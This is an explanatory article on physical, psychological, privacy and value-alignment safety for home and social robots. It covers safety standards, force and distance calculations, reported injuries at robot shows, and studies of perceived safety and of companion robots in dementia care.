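# Four kinds of safety for social robots (physical, psychological, privacy and value alignment) and how they conflict

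## Social robots and the four kinds of safety

A social robot is a machine with a physical body, designed to interact with people through social signals such as speech, gaze, gesture or touch. An animated face on a screen may hold the same conversation, but it cannot knock anyone over, follow them into another room or pick up their medicine. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that combine robots with large language models, gives the usual definition of a robot as a physical agent that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors (motors, arms or wheels). A welding arm in a car factory fits that definition, but it is not a social robot because interacting with people is not part of its job.

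The robots that fit this description have little else in common. Paro, a soft robotic seal, keeps people with dementia company. Purrble, a plush animal for children, vibrates with a fast "heartbeat" that slows when a child cuddles it, in the hope that the child calms down too. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) examines it for hazards. Pepper, a small humanoid on wheels, receives visitors. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a literature review, mentions a bank system in which Pepper takes customers' fingerprints to identify them. NEO, a humanoid for household chores from the robotics company 1X, costs $20,000. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes it as 5 feet 6 inches tall, soft-bodied and slow, and able to work for four hours on a charge.

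Humanoid robots are still rare in homes. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) put worldwide shipments of all types of humanoids at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but they class those meant to tidy a house as prototypes. Much of what we can say about the safety of humanoids at home therefore comes from simpler machines, laboratory studies and imagined cases.

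In a current social robot, sensors (cameras, microphones, touch pads) feed a large AI model, and the model's output drives the body. In the humanoid of *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* (2026), the model reasons over sight, sound and stored memories, and software turns the result into coordinated speech, facial expressions and upper-body gestures. Many robots cannot carry enough computing power for this, so remote servers handle speech or object recognition over the internet. Some robots also use teleoperation, in which a distant person sees through the robot's sensors and controls it. 1X's NEO runs on a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own, and the first units were to depend partly on teleoperation, according to Abdullahi in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that early buyers must agree to let company employees in virtual-reality headsets look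 around their homes through the robot's cameras and steer it, partly to collect training data. 1X planned deliveries by December 2026 but did not specify which tasks the robot would manage alone, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

Purrble is a toy with only touch sensors, a gyroscope and a counter, yet children treat it as alive. Stroking its back adds a point to the counter, and turning it upside down subtracts twenty. It has no camera, microphone or network connection, so nobody can spy through it.

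### Hazard, harm, risk and the four kinds

*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (Martinetti et al., 2021) collects definitions of harm, hazard and risk from the international standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends partly on how exposed people are and whether they can get out of the way. If a toy bear crawls across the floor, the bear underfoot is the hazard and a broken hip is the harm. A ten-year-old and her grandmother face the same hazard but very different risks. The standards define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", so a safe robot can still hurt somebody, and calling it safe means that someone has decided how much risk is tolerable and for whom.

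Physical safety is freedom from bodily injury caused by the robot's movement, contact, fall, heat, power or handling of objects. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), the main physical safety concern among caregivers, therapists and relatives was that a resident might suddenly lose strength or stumble over something on the floor while a robot walked her to the therapy room. Limits on contact force and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, address physical safety.

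Psychological safety is freedom from mental harm that the robot causes, such as fear, stress, unhealthy dependence or grief. (Management writers use the same phrase for teams whose members can speak freely.) Winfield and colleagues give the example of a child who relies on Purrble and grows more anxious when the batteries die or a sibling has it. Perceived safety is narrower. It is how safe a person feels near the robot, and the feeling can be wrong in either direction. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) describes a worker beside a fast robot arm with a sharp tool, who stays tense even if the controls reliably prevent injury. The opposite mistake is overtrust, in which a person feels safe while relying on a robot more than its abilities justify.

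Privacy is a person's control over who observes, infers, stores and shares facts about them, and over who enters their space. Smart speakers have made concerns about information familiar, but a mobile robot can also enter private spaces. Participants in *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of concerns about domestic social robots, worried in particular about robots going into children's rooms. *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists NEO's cameras, microphones and remote operators as a hazard, but it recorded no actual harm at the time.

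Value alignment is the fit between what the robot does and the interests, wishes and norms of the people it affects. Suppose a son tells the robot to keep his father indoors, and it blocks the hallway whenever the father reaches for his coat. The robot takes away the father's agency, even though it doesn't injure him or send data out of the house. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots in situations where human values conflict, defines agency as the practical capacity to act on one's own beliefs and values without being constrained or forced by the robot. *RobotValues* also counts privacy and welfare as values, which raises the question of whether value alignment includes the other three kinds of safety.

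### How the idea of robot safety widened

Manufacturers kept early industrial robots safe by separating them from workers. Later, collaborative robots began sharing a workspace with people, which removed that barrier. Martinetti and colleagues point to a small edit in the standards from this later period, when the drafters removed "physical" from "physical injury" in the definition of harm. They did so both because injury already means physical damage and because they wanted a reading broad enough to include unreasonable psychological stress. These reasons conflict, since psychological stress would not count as harm if injury only meant physical damage. A manufacturer therefore cannot tell from the definition alone whether a frightening robot is unsafe.

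Researchers were less ambiguous. In a 2017 survey, summarised by Akalin and colleagues, Lasota, Fong and Shah divided safe interaction into physical and psychological safety. They asked that nothing about the robot, including its gaze, posture and speech, cause stress or discomfort. The European Parliament wrote in the same year that people may use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm". The 2025 elder-care study still uses this division, and *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of social norms in physical settings, includes both stress and injury under safety but puts privacy in a separate category.

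Akalin and colleagues changed the pair into a trio of physical safety, perceived safety and cyber security. They added cyber security because a successful attack damages the other two. An intruder can spy through a domestic robot's sensors or take control of its movement, which may injure someone and will certainly alarm them. The trio has two gaps. Perceived safety covers only what the user notices, so it misses the harm to a child who is happy in an unhealthy attachment to a toy. Cyber security keeps out intruders, but it doesn't stop a 1X employee from looking into a kitchen under a contract the owner agreed to, even though the owner's visitors may object.

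Two years earlier, Martinetti and colleagues had proposed five dimensions, mostly with workplaces in mind: interaction (physical and social), psychosocial, cyber, temporal and societal. The temporal dimension, the most original, covers delayed harm. For example, a walking exoskeleton can make muscles work abnormally, causing problems that appear only after long use. A robot that learns or receives new software may also no longer match the one that was certified. The societal dimension includes job losses and the loss of skills among workers who rely too much on machines.

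The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, came before all of these and went further. BSI, the national standards body, published it in April 2016, according to the catalogue entry for *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and replaced it with a revision in 2023. Winfield and colleagues quote its definition of ethical harm: "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 text listed 20 hazards in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, environmental), including deception, addiction, breaches of confidentiality and loss of employment. Physical hazards also count as ethical hazards, according to BSI (2023), but the guide leaves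 their treatment to the ordinary safety standards. This breadth makes the guide harder to test against, because a laboratory can check a robot against a numerical limit on force, but the definition of ethical harm provides no number to check.

Winfield and colleagues tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a cloud chatbot and a mode that lets parents watch and listen remotely. They found 13 hazards and rated each as high, medium or low. They rated four as high: a child who cannot tell whether the bear or a parent is listening, parents who rely on the bear as a childminder, weak security, and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents. They rated the two physical hazards, tripping and an overheating battery, no higher than medium. These ratings are one team's judgements about an imaginary toy, but they led the team to remove the childminder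 function. Some of the remedies are also in tension. To protect privacy, the team would delete personal data sent to the cloud as soon as the robot has used it, but to explain accidents, they would have the bear keep a secure local record of its last few hours.

The broadest recent scheme comes from policy research. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), written for governments, sorts the risks of AI systems with bodies into physical, informational, economic and social. Informational risk includes misinformation as well as lost privacy. Economic risk covers displaced workers, inequality and concentrated power, so it extends to people who never meet a robot. Social risk includes bias, unclear liability and unhealthy relationships with robots.

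| Division | Physical safety | Psychological safety | Privacy | Value alignment | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akalin and colleagues | Physical safety | Perceived safety | Cyber security, in part | None | None |
| Martinetti and colleagues | Physical interaction | Social interaction, psychosocial effects | Cyber dimension, in part | None | Societal dimension |
| BS 8611 | Left to safety standards | Psychological harm, such as addiction | Breaches of privacy and confidentiality | Deception, in part | Lost jobs, environmental harm |
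| Winfield and colleagues on RoboTed | Physical risks | Psychological risks | Privacy and security risks | None | Environmental risks |
| Perlo and colleagues | Physical risks | Unhealthy relationships | Privacy violations | Bias, in part | Economic risks |

Dividing safety into these four kinds is one useful approach among several. It leaves out effects on the labour market and landfill. Oruma (2023) instead uses physical safety, data privacy, cybersecurity and legal or ethical matters for robots in public spaces, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) calls for safety, behaviour that people can interpret, and an accurate public understanding of what the robot can do. The four kinds used here classify harms by what a person near the robot could lose. This suits a study of conflicts because the same robot can protect one of these things while endangering another.

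Value alignment is the emptiest column in the table. Perlo and colleagues mention misaligned behaviour, but as a cause of accidents. This is probably because safety engineering developed around machines whose tasks were decided in advance, so engineers only had to consider what might go wrong while the machine carried them out. A robot that takes spoken requests from a whole family has no such predetermined task.

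Research effort is also uneven. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* started from 3,973 database records and kept 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025, 50 of them from 2025. Physical safety had the largest share and ethical and social questions the second largest, ahead of cybersecurity and standards. That ranking somewhat overstates the attention given to ethical and social questions, because the category combines trust, privacy, loneliness and children's attachment, which make up most of the three non-physical kinds of safety. The review covered only publications in English and had no access to companies' unpublished work. Its findings are still consistent with *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023), which calls perceived safety an under-addressed topic in robotics.

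### A thud behind the bathroom door

An older woman has forbidden her home robot to enter the bathroom. One evening, while she is in there with the door shut, its microphones pick up a thud. She may have fallen, or it may have been a shampoo bottle.

The robot could endanger her physical safety by staying out, since every minute without help could worsen a head injury, or by pushing the door open and striking her where she lies. Her psychological safety is also at risk either way. Lying on the tiles with nobody coming is frightening, but if she is undressed and unhurt, a machine rolling in would be frightening too, and she might never feel at ease in the room again. Entering would also intrude on her privacy, and the camera images may travel to a server or a distant operator. Value alignment depends on what she meant by the rule. She made it for her own reasons, and she may never have considered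 whether it should hold when she cannot get up, or she may have thought carefully and decided that it should.

The robot can call to her through the door, alert someone, go in, or do nothing. Its designers have to decide beforehand which of these it tries, in what order, and after how long a silence.

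## Physical safety

A social robot can injure someone by hitting them, trapping their hand, falling over, spilling hot tea or stopping in the wrong place. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) sorts harmful contact into collisions, crushing (rolling over a foot or pinning someone against a wall), pushes that end in a fall, swipes with a sharp or hot edge, dragging by a caught sleeve, and touches that pinch, burn or give an electric shock.

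One of their imagined cases involves several of these within a few seconds. A humanoid carrying luggage through an airport taps a woman on the shoulder because she is in its way. She turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. It throws its arms forward to recover and hits a passer-by. The arm is built to yield, so the passer-by is unhurt, but the recoil spins the robot towards the wheelchair user it is following. The wheelchair automatically avoids obstacles, so it swerves away and rolls over a frail person's foot. Both machines did what their designers wanted. The injury is serious only because the person is frail, and a ski boot would have prevented it.

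Other injuries happen without a collision. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision of the international safety standard for service robots, has separate headings for batteries, extreme temperatures, the sudden release of stored energy, and tipping over while carrying a load. A robot can also endanger someone while staying within every limit on force, for example by gently handing a toddler a mug of boiling water. That is a failure of semantic safety, which belongs under value alignment.

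### Injuries at robot shows

The clearest recent records of people hurt by humanoids come from public shows in China. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class visited the science museum in Xiangyang to watch a robot perform. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a news report, the robot took two steps forward, turned with one leg raised and kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth. Her mother, who watched the surveillance footage, said the girl had been standing still. The girl lost four milk teeth, two of them later during treatment, and still has a scar on her lip. The museum said the robot was in a rehearsal phase and its operator had misjudged the safe distance. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reported that the company that ran the show settled with the family in August 2026 and that the museum still puts on robot shows.

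On 1 June 2026 a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi kicked a boy in the abdomen. Children were standing close by with no clear barrier. The boy was not seriously hurt, and nobody has established why the robot kicked him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), reports that in Chengdu in February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked down an older person in the front row.

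A manager who runs robot shows at another park told the magazine that the industry has no agreed safe distance and that it is unclear whether operators need a licence. Most venues keep the robot on a stage or tape off the area and post a guard, but these precautions are voluntary.

These cases provide little evidence of how often robots injure people, because nobody counts the shows without injuries and home robots don't need to perform roundhouse kicks. But they do show how little protection there can be. In Xiangyang, the only safeguard was a person with a remote control, and when he misjudged the distance, nothing else protected the child from the robot's kick.

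### Limiting the force of contact

Factories have had to solve a similar problem since collaborative robots began working beside people. Engineers there either limit how hard a robot can hit someone or keep it too far away to hit them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, contains formulas for both methods. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's requirements, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

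The force method sets different limits for bumps and clamps because people can tolerate much more force in a bump. In a bump, or transient contact, the body part can recoil, while in a clamp, or quasi-static contact, it is stuck between the robot and something else, such as a table.

For a bump, engineers treat the body part as a spring. Its stiffness, k, is the force it takes to compress the spring by a given distance. The robot and the body part meet at a relative speed v, and their combined effective mass is

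μ = (m_H × m_R) / (m_H + m_R)

where m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R is the effective mass of the robot. For a robot arm, m_R is half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the arm is carrying. The energy that the spring has to absorb is ½μv². A spring that is pushing back with force F has stored F²/2k. Setting these equal and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

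v = F / √(μk)

For a bump to an adult's chest, the specification lists a maximum force of 280 newtons (about the weight of a 28 kg suitcase), a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective body mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass is μ = 600/55, or 10.9 kg. The stiffness is 25,000 N/m in standard units, so the maximum speed is v = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s, a slow walk. At that speed the chest compresses by about 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from 16 cm.

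A heavier robot has to move more slowly, but the permitted speed never falls below 0.28 m/s because μ cannot exceed the 40 kg of the chest. The limit differs for other body parts. The vendor guide *Cobot Safety* gives the stiffness of a hand as 75 N/mm, three times that of the chest, but a hand is also far lighter and moves out of the way easily unless there is a table behind it.

The formula has two gaps. It covers only total force, but a narrow edge can concentrate a modest force on a small patch of skin, so the specification also limits pressure. The formula also leaves out the tool the robot is holding. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reported that Roberta Nelson Shea, an expert on robot safety, asked a 2016 conference whether an application is acceptable if the robot is too weak to hurt anyone but is holding a knife. People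 may well want a home robot for tasks that require a knife.

### Why the limits do not fit children or frail people

The force limits come from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 body regions of 100 people to find how hard they could press before pain began, according to Control Design. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested more than 100 people for the insurer of the woodworking and metalworking industries, using a pendulum to deliver impacts and an algometer to press on the skin. This research began with workplace requirements, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by Germany's accident insurers.

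A designer cannot adapt these limits to a child just by entering a smaller body mass. If we change only the mass in the chest example, from 40 kg to 10 kg, the permitted speed rises from 0.54 to 0.72 m/s because a lighter body recoils more easily. The physics is sound, but the higher speed is not a safe limit for a child, because the 280 N limit came from adults and we have no reason to think a child's chest tolerates the same force or has the same stiffness. A child who recoils easily may also fall and hit her head on the floor, and a robot arm at the height of an adult's chest may be level with her face.

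Salvini and colleagues cite work showing that limits based on pain thresholds may not prevent injury in some situations. Direct tests of injury have given conflicting results. When mobile robots weighing 80 to 200 kg hit dummies of six- and ten-year-old children at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s, the probability of even minor injury was low. But other researchers concluded from experiments with robot arms that injury is unavoidable above 16 kg unless the robot almost stops near people.

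Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. The same blow can count as minor when judged by head acceleration and serious when judged by chest compression. The machines also differ. Most injury data come from light robots moving at 2 to 18 m/s, whereas mobile robots weigh 20 to 250 kg and rarely exceed 2 m/s. I would not use either result to set a speed for a robot that helps an eighty-year-old with brittle bones.

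### Keeping a distance

The other method avoids contact altogether. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach a moving part. The minimum gap is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows this calculation for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a stop.

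| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot travels while reacting | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for a hand that reaches in before the sensors detect it, and for errors in locating the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.20 m |
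| S | Minimum gap | Sum | about 0.97 m |

Two thirds of the gap comes from the person's movement. Halving the robot's speed shortens the gap by only about 6 cm if its braking time stays the same, so faster sensors and better brakes help more than a slower robot. The assumed walking speed is also based on adults. In its 2024 draft, ISO refers designers to a standard on placing safeguards according to how fast people approach and, in a footnote, advises them to consider whether its data suit elderly people and children. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the minimum gap to about 1.5 m, which is more than many hallways allow.

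A robot that keeps 0.97 m away cannot hand anyone a cup, because the distance runs from the robot's nearest moving part to the nearest part of the person, including the gripper and outstretched fingers. The robot could put the cup on a table and back off, or hold it out and stay still until the person takes it. Either might work for a healthy adult, but some people who need the robot's help cannot lift a cup from a table. Helping someone out of bed requires contact. A useful home robot therefore has to keep its distance while it moves fast and rely on force limits once it comes close, but researchers derived those limits from healthy workers.

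### A robot that falls when it loses power

Stopping safely is harder for a two-legged humanoid than for a factory arm. As a last resort, a factory arm can be stopped by cutting the power and letting its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot would fall without power, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, which engineers call dynamic stability.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average height and weight of current humanoids as 163 cm and 66 kg. Nearly all models have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. If one fails completely, it may tumble or slump and trap anything underneath, such as a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. If the average humanoid's centre of mass is halfway up its body, a fall to the floor releases about 530 joules, over 300 times the energy in the chest example. Someone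 in the way would absorb only part of that energy, but even a small part is enough to break a bone.

Leaving the power on can be dangerous too. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), another AI-generated incident entry, describes a test in which Unitree's H1 humanoid began moving violently and knocked over the computer controlling it. According to the entry, the cause was badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot. The movements ended only when the power was cut completely. In that case, an emergency stop that kept the balancing software running would have made things worse.

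Designers can reduce the risk of falls but not eliminate it. A robot can kneel or sit before it switches off, if the fault leaves it a second or two. It can steer its fall towards empty floor, as a robot in one of Salvini and colleagues' examples does when children push it. A wide, heavy base on wheels prevents most falls, but a robot built this way can't climb stairs. According to Prather and Keller, most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, so they offer little guidance on which of these measures is good enough.

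### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 is little help in a home because it applies to industrial robots. Akshay Chalana, a reader, pointed out in a comment on The Robot Report's article that the new edition allows for humanoids in factories but leaves out the hazards of their moving around.

The nearest equivalent for homes is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, physical assistants (such as exoskeletons) and robots that carry people. It excludes robot toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, anything that flies or floats, and anything faster than 20 km/h. Purrble and the imaginary RoboTed would probably count as toys, and a companion robot sold as a medical device would also be excluded. Even for the robots it covers, the 2014 edition notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed at the time.

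ISO's 2024 draft extends the standard to personal and professional service robots. It drops robots that carry people, adds clauses on cyber security, data protection and the use of lifts, and keeps the exclusions for toys and medical devices. By mid-2026 the final draft had reached the approval phase, the status also listed in the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics*.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision misses the main difficulty. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, a man who starts using his robot as a handrail may fall the first time it rolls away, even if laboratory tests have confirmed that its arms are gentle and its brakes are quick. Lee objects that the revision acknowledges some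 of these hazards but sets no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. He also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, given that older people have little say in the working groups.

The draft touches on this in its clauses on the robot's autonomous decisions and on whether people notice the robot, each of which includes a part on verification. But checking that a warning light works is much easier than checking how a household will behave after six months with a robot, and Lee does not offer a test for household behavior either.

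China has moved faster on humanoids. 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the country's first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers simulated testing. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) interview with one of the drafters, gives a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. The newspaper calls this a red line for safety, although it is a recommendation.

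If an average 66 kg humanoid walked into an adult's chest at the recommended 0.5 m/s and its whole mass acted as one rigid block, the formula gives a force of about 395 N, well above the factory limit of 280 N. To stay within that limit, the robot could walk no faster than about 0.35 m/s. This calculation overstates the danger from a robot with padding and joints that yield, but it suggests that the recommended speed does not guarantee a harmless bump, even for a healthy adult. Limiting walking speed also does not prevent injuries from a swinging leg, like those to the children in Xiangyang and Urumqi.

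Most of the other figures in the interview concern competence. The robot must update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second, and it must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, or 85% for soft or fragile ones. The drafter describes such figures as minimums. A robot that only just meets them could fumble one rigid object in ten, which is tolerable when it is sorting parcels but much less so when it is picking up a mug of hot coffee.

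### Gentle contact in a crowd

Stopping may not be safe in a packed railway station, though both methods from the factory treat it as the safe choice. A robot that stops whenever someone comes near will soon have no free path, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. It then becomes an obstacle, and people behind it may walk into it or into each other. Salvini and colleagues argue that at some crowd densities, softly pushing one person ahead would be less dangerous than stopping and risking a larger collision.

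People in crowds often brush past each other, so researchers have tried giving robots the same ability. In one experiment that Salvini and colleagues describe, a robot arm touched stationary people on the arm or back, and they moved fairly consistently in the direction of the push. Another team built a robot that rubs its forearm along a person's body to get through a narrow space.

These are early results from people standing still in a laboratory, which is very different from hurrying for a train. The person may turn round at the wrong moment, a coat may catch in a joint, or the mechanism that softens the contact may fail. Some people will also find the touch frightening, which is a conflict between physical and psychological safety.

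The definition of physical safety concerns injury rather than contact, so it allows a robot to touch people in a crowd when that is the less dangerous option. But its list of causes leaves out obstruction, and a stationary robot may cause two pedestrians to collide without touching either. To cover that case, the definition has to include where the robot stands as well as how it moves. Before deciding that a robot should stop for everyone, a designer therefore has to compare the risk of a gentle push with the risk of stopping, at the crowd density the robot will meet.

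## Psychological safety

A robot that nudges a commuter aside in a crowded station may leave her unhurt but shaken. She may have felt unsafe for a moment, her heart may have raced, or she may avoid the station for months. Researchers often treat these three effects as one, although each can occur without the others.

Feeling unsafe is a judgement about the present situation, and it can pass without consequences. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, had a robot pester and belittle volunteers, yet most still said they had enjoyed the session and would recommend it to friends. Stress is a bodily response that people don't always notice. The same paper cites earlier work in which sensors detected mental strain that people had not reported. Lasting harm, such as dependence on the robot, withdrawal from other people, or grief when the robot goes, takes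 weeks or months to appear. A child who adores a companion robot may feel safe and relaxed every time they talk, and still grieve when it stops working.

### What each measure misses

Researchers usually measure perceived safety by asking people how they feel. The Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, include three safety items on which people place themselves between two words: anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, quiescent or surprised. These words describe a mood, so someone who arrives worried about an exam will make the robot look unsafe, and someone who is relaxed because he overestimates the robot will make it look safe. People also usually answer afterwards, when a moment of fright may have faded. Some studies of automated cars avoid this delay by having pedestrians hold down a button for as long as they feel safe, which records when the feeling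 changes but not why.

Wearable sensors record heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. They can detect strain that people don't notice or won't admit to, but fear, excitement and mental arithmetic all raise heart rate in much the same way. One study that Akalin and colleagues review found no relationship between heart rate and people's sense of security.

Behaviour is harder to fake, and researchers can record how far away people stand, whether they flinch and how soon they leave. But some people stay out of politeness or because they can't move. Akalin and colleagues told their volunteers to remain seated, and one woman said she felt trapped when the robot came closer because she could not back away. Measuring how far she retreated would not have shown this.

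To measure lasting effects, researchers need to repeat clinical scales over weeks or months, such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale or the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, on which carers record how often a person with dementia paces, shouts or hits out. These studies need a comparison group, because a new medicine or a roommate's death can change someone's mood more than a robot does. The scales also don't measure what happens after the last visit, when researchers often take the robot away.

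Results from different studies are hard to combine. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* found that the 86 studies it reviewed of robots with language models were largely exploratory and varied widely in their set-ups and measures.

### What makes people feel unsafe

Akalin and colleagues explain perceived safety through human-related factors, which are states of the person such as trust, and robot-related factors, which a designer can change, such as how often the robot makes mistakes. Their later taxonomy lists six human-related factors.

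| Human-related factor | Meaning | Robot-related factors that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | The person is not uneasy or annoyed | Noise, response speed, smoothness of movement |
| Experience and familiarity | The person knows robots from earlier contact | Appearance, length and frequency of contact |
| Predictability and transparency | The person understands what the robot is doing, why, and what comes next | Gaze, displays, spoken explanations |
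| Sense of control | The person is in charge of the interaction | Degree of autonomy, direction of approach |
| Trust | The person is willing to rely on the robot | Failures, false alarms, reliability |
| Context of use | The task and its setting | The robot's role and its competence at the task |

The factors overlap. In one study, people who led a robot on a leash felt both less safe and less in control when it followed behind them than when it went in front. Context can also change how safe people feel with the same robot. In another study, people who watched videos commented that they would feel safer with a robot that looked for lost objects than with one that reminded them to take important medication.

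To test some of these factors, Akalin and colleagues had 27 adults aged 20 to 37 play a quiz game with Pepper, a small wheeled humanoid. Most were students without a technical background, and 18 had never seen a real robot. Pepper asked general knowledge questions aloud, while an experimenter behind a one-way mirror secretly handled its speech recognition. Each volunteer went through five conditions of three or four minutes and filled out questionnaires after each. The normal quiz always came first. Half the volunteers then encountered the faulty behaviour early and the rest late, but the timing made no difference to their safety ratings.

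| Condition | What Pepper did | Perceived safety (1–5) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gave neutral feedback | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Discomfort | Belittled every answer, right or wrong | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Unpredictability | Announced an error, went to sleep, then rolled up with an alarming sound and opened and closed its hands | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
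| Loss of control | Came within about 0.6 m, showed sums and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Distrust | Stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

Only the last two conditions made people feel significantly less safe than the baseline. The volunteers felt least safe with a robot that could not understand them. They barely lowered their ratings when the robot started up and rolled towards them as they sat, with an alarm sounding, though an engineer concerned with collisions would probably worry most about that behaviour. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people tolerate brief odd behaviour if it does not affect the task. Several volunteers also said they felt comfortable because the experimenter behind the mirror could step in, a safeguard that people at home would not have.

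Perceived safety correlated positively with comfort (0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). These correlations support the theory less strongly than their size suggests, because the safety questionnaire itself included the pairs "uncomfortable–comfortable", "lack in control–in control" and "unreliable–reliable", so they partly come from asking about the same thing twice. The result for the unresponsive robot is less affected because it compares the robot's behaviours, although a low safety score may still mean that people found the robot unreliable more than dangerous.

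Average heart rate was highest in the baseline, even though people reported feeling safest then, and it fell as the session went on. Akalin and colleagues think it fell because the novelty was wearing off. They also trained software to predict from the sensor data whether a person had rated a condition above or below their own average. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for software that used facial expressions. But they had to discard the sensor data of 11 volunteers, and if readings from the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, the software would be less accurate for new people. Because it learned from questionnaire answers, it also cannot be relied on to detect strain that people don't report.

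In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report from a brain study that errors make people more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. This may be because a lively face raises expectations that the rest of the robot fails to meet.

### Benefits for older people

Evidence of benefit is strongest for simple animal-like robots in care homes. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care facilities to three groups. The 415 residents, all with dementia, received the robotic seal Paro, a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, or their usual care. Residents in the two Paro groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks.

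In coded video, residents with the working robot scored 13.06 points higher for visual engagement and 3.61 points higher for verbal engagement than those with the switched-off one. Compared with usual care, the working robot raised pleasure by 1.12 points and reduced agitation by 3.33 points, but the Cohen-Mansfield scale showed no difference in agitation between the groups. The working robot did better than the switched-off one only on engagement, so much of the emotional benefit may come from having something soft to hold. A care home that wants calmer residents could reasonably try a plush toy first, since it needs no charging and costs far less.

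Two smaller trials measured loneliness. *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) followed 40 residents in New Zealand for 12 weeks and found that loneliness fell among those who joined group sessions with Paro, compared with those who did other activities. Residents also talked to each other about the robot, so it may have helped by giving them a shared topic. *Animal-Assisted Therapy and Loneliness in Nursing Homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared visits from a living dog with visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO among 38 residents. Both reduced loneliness relative to no visits, and residents became attached to both.

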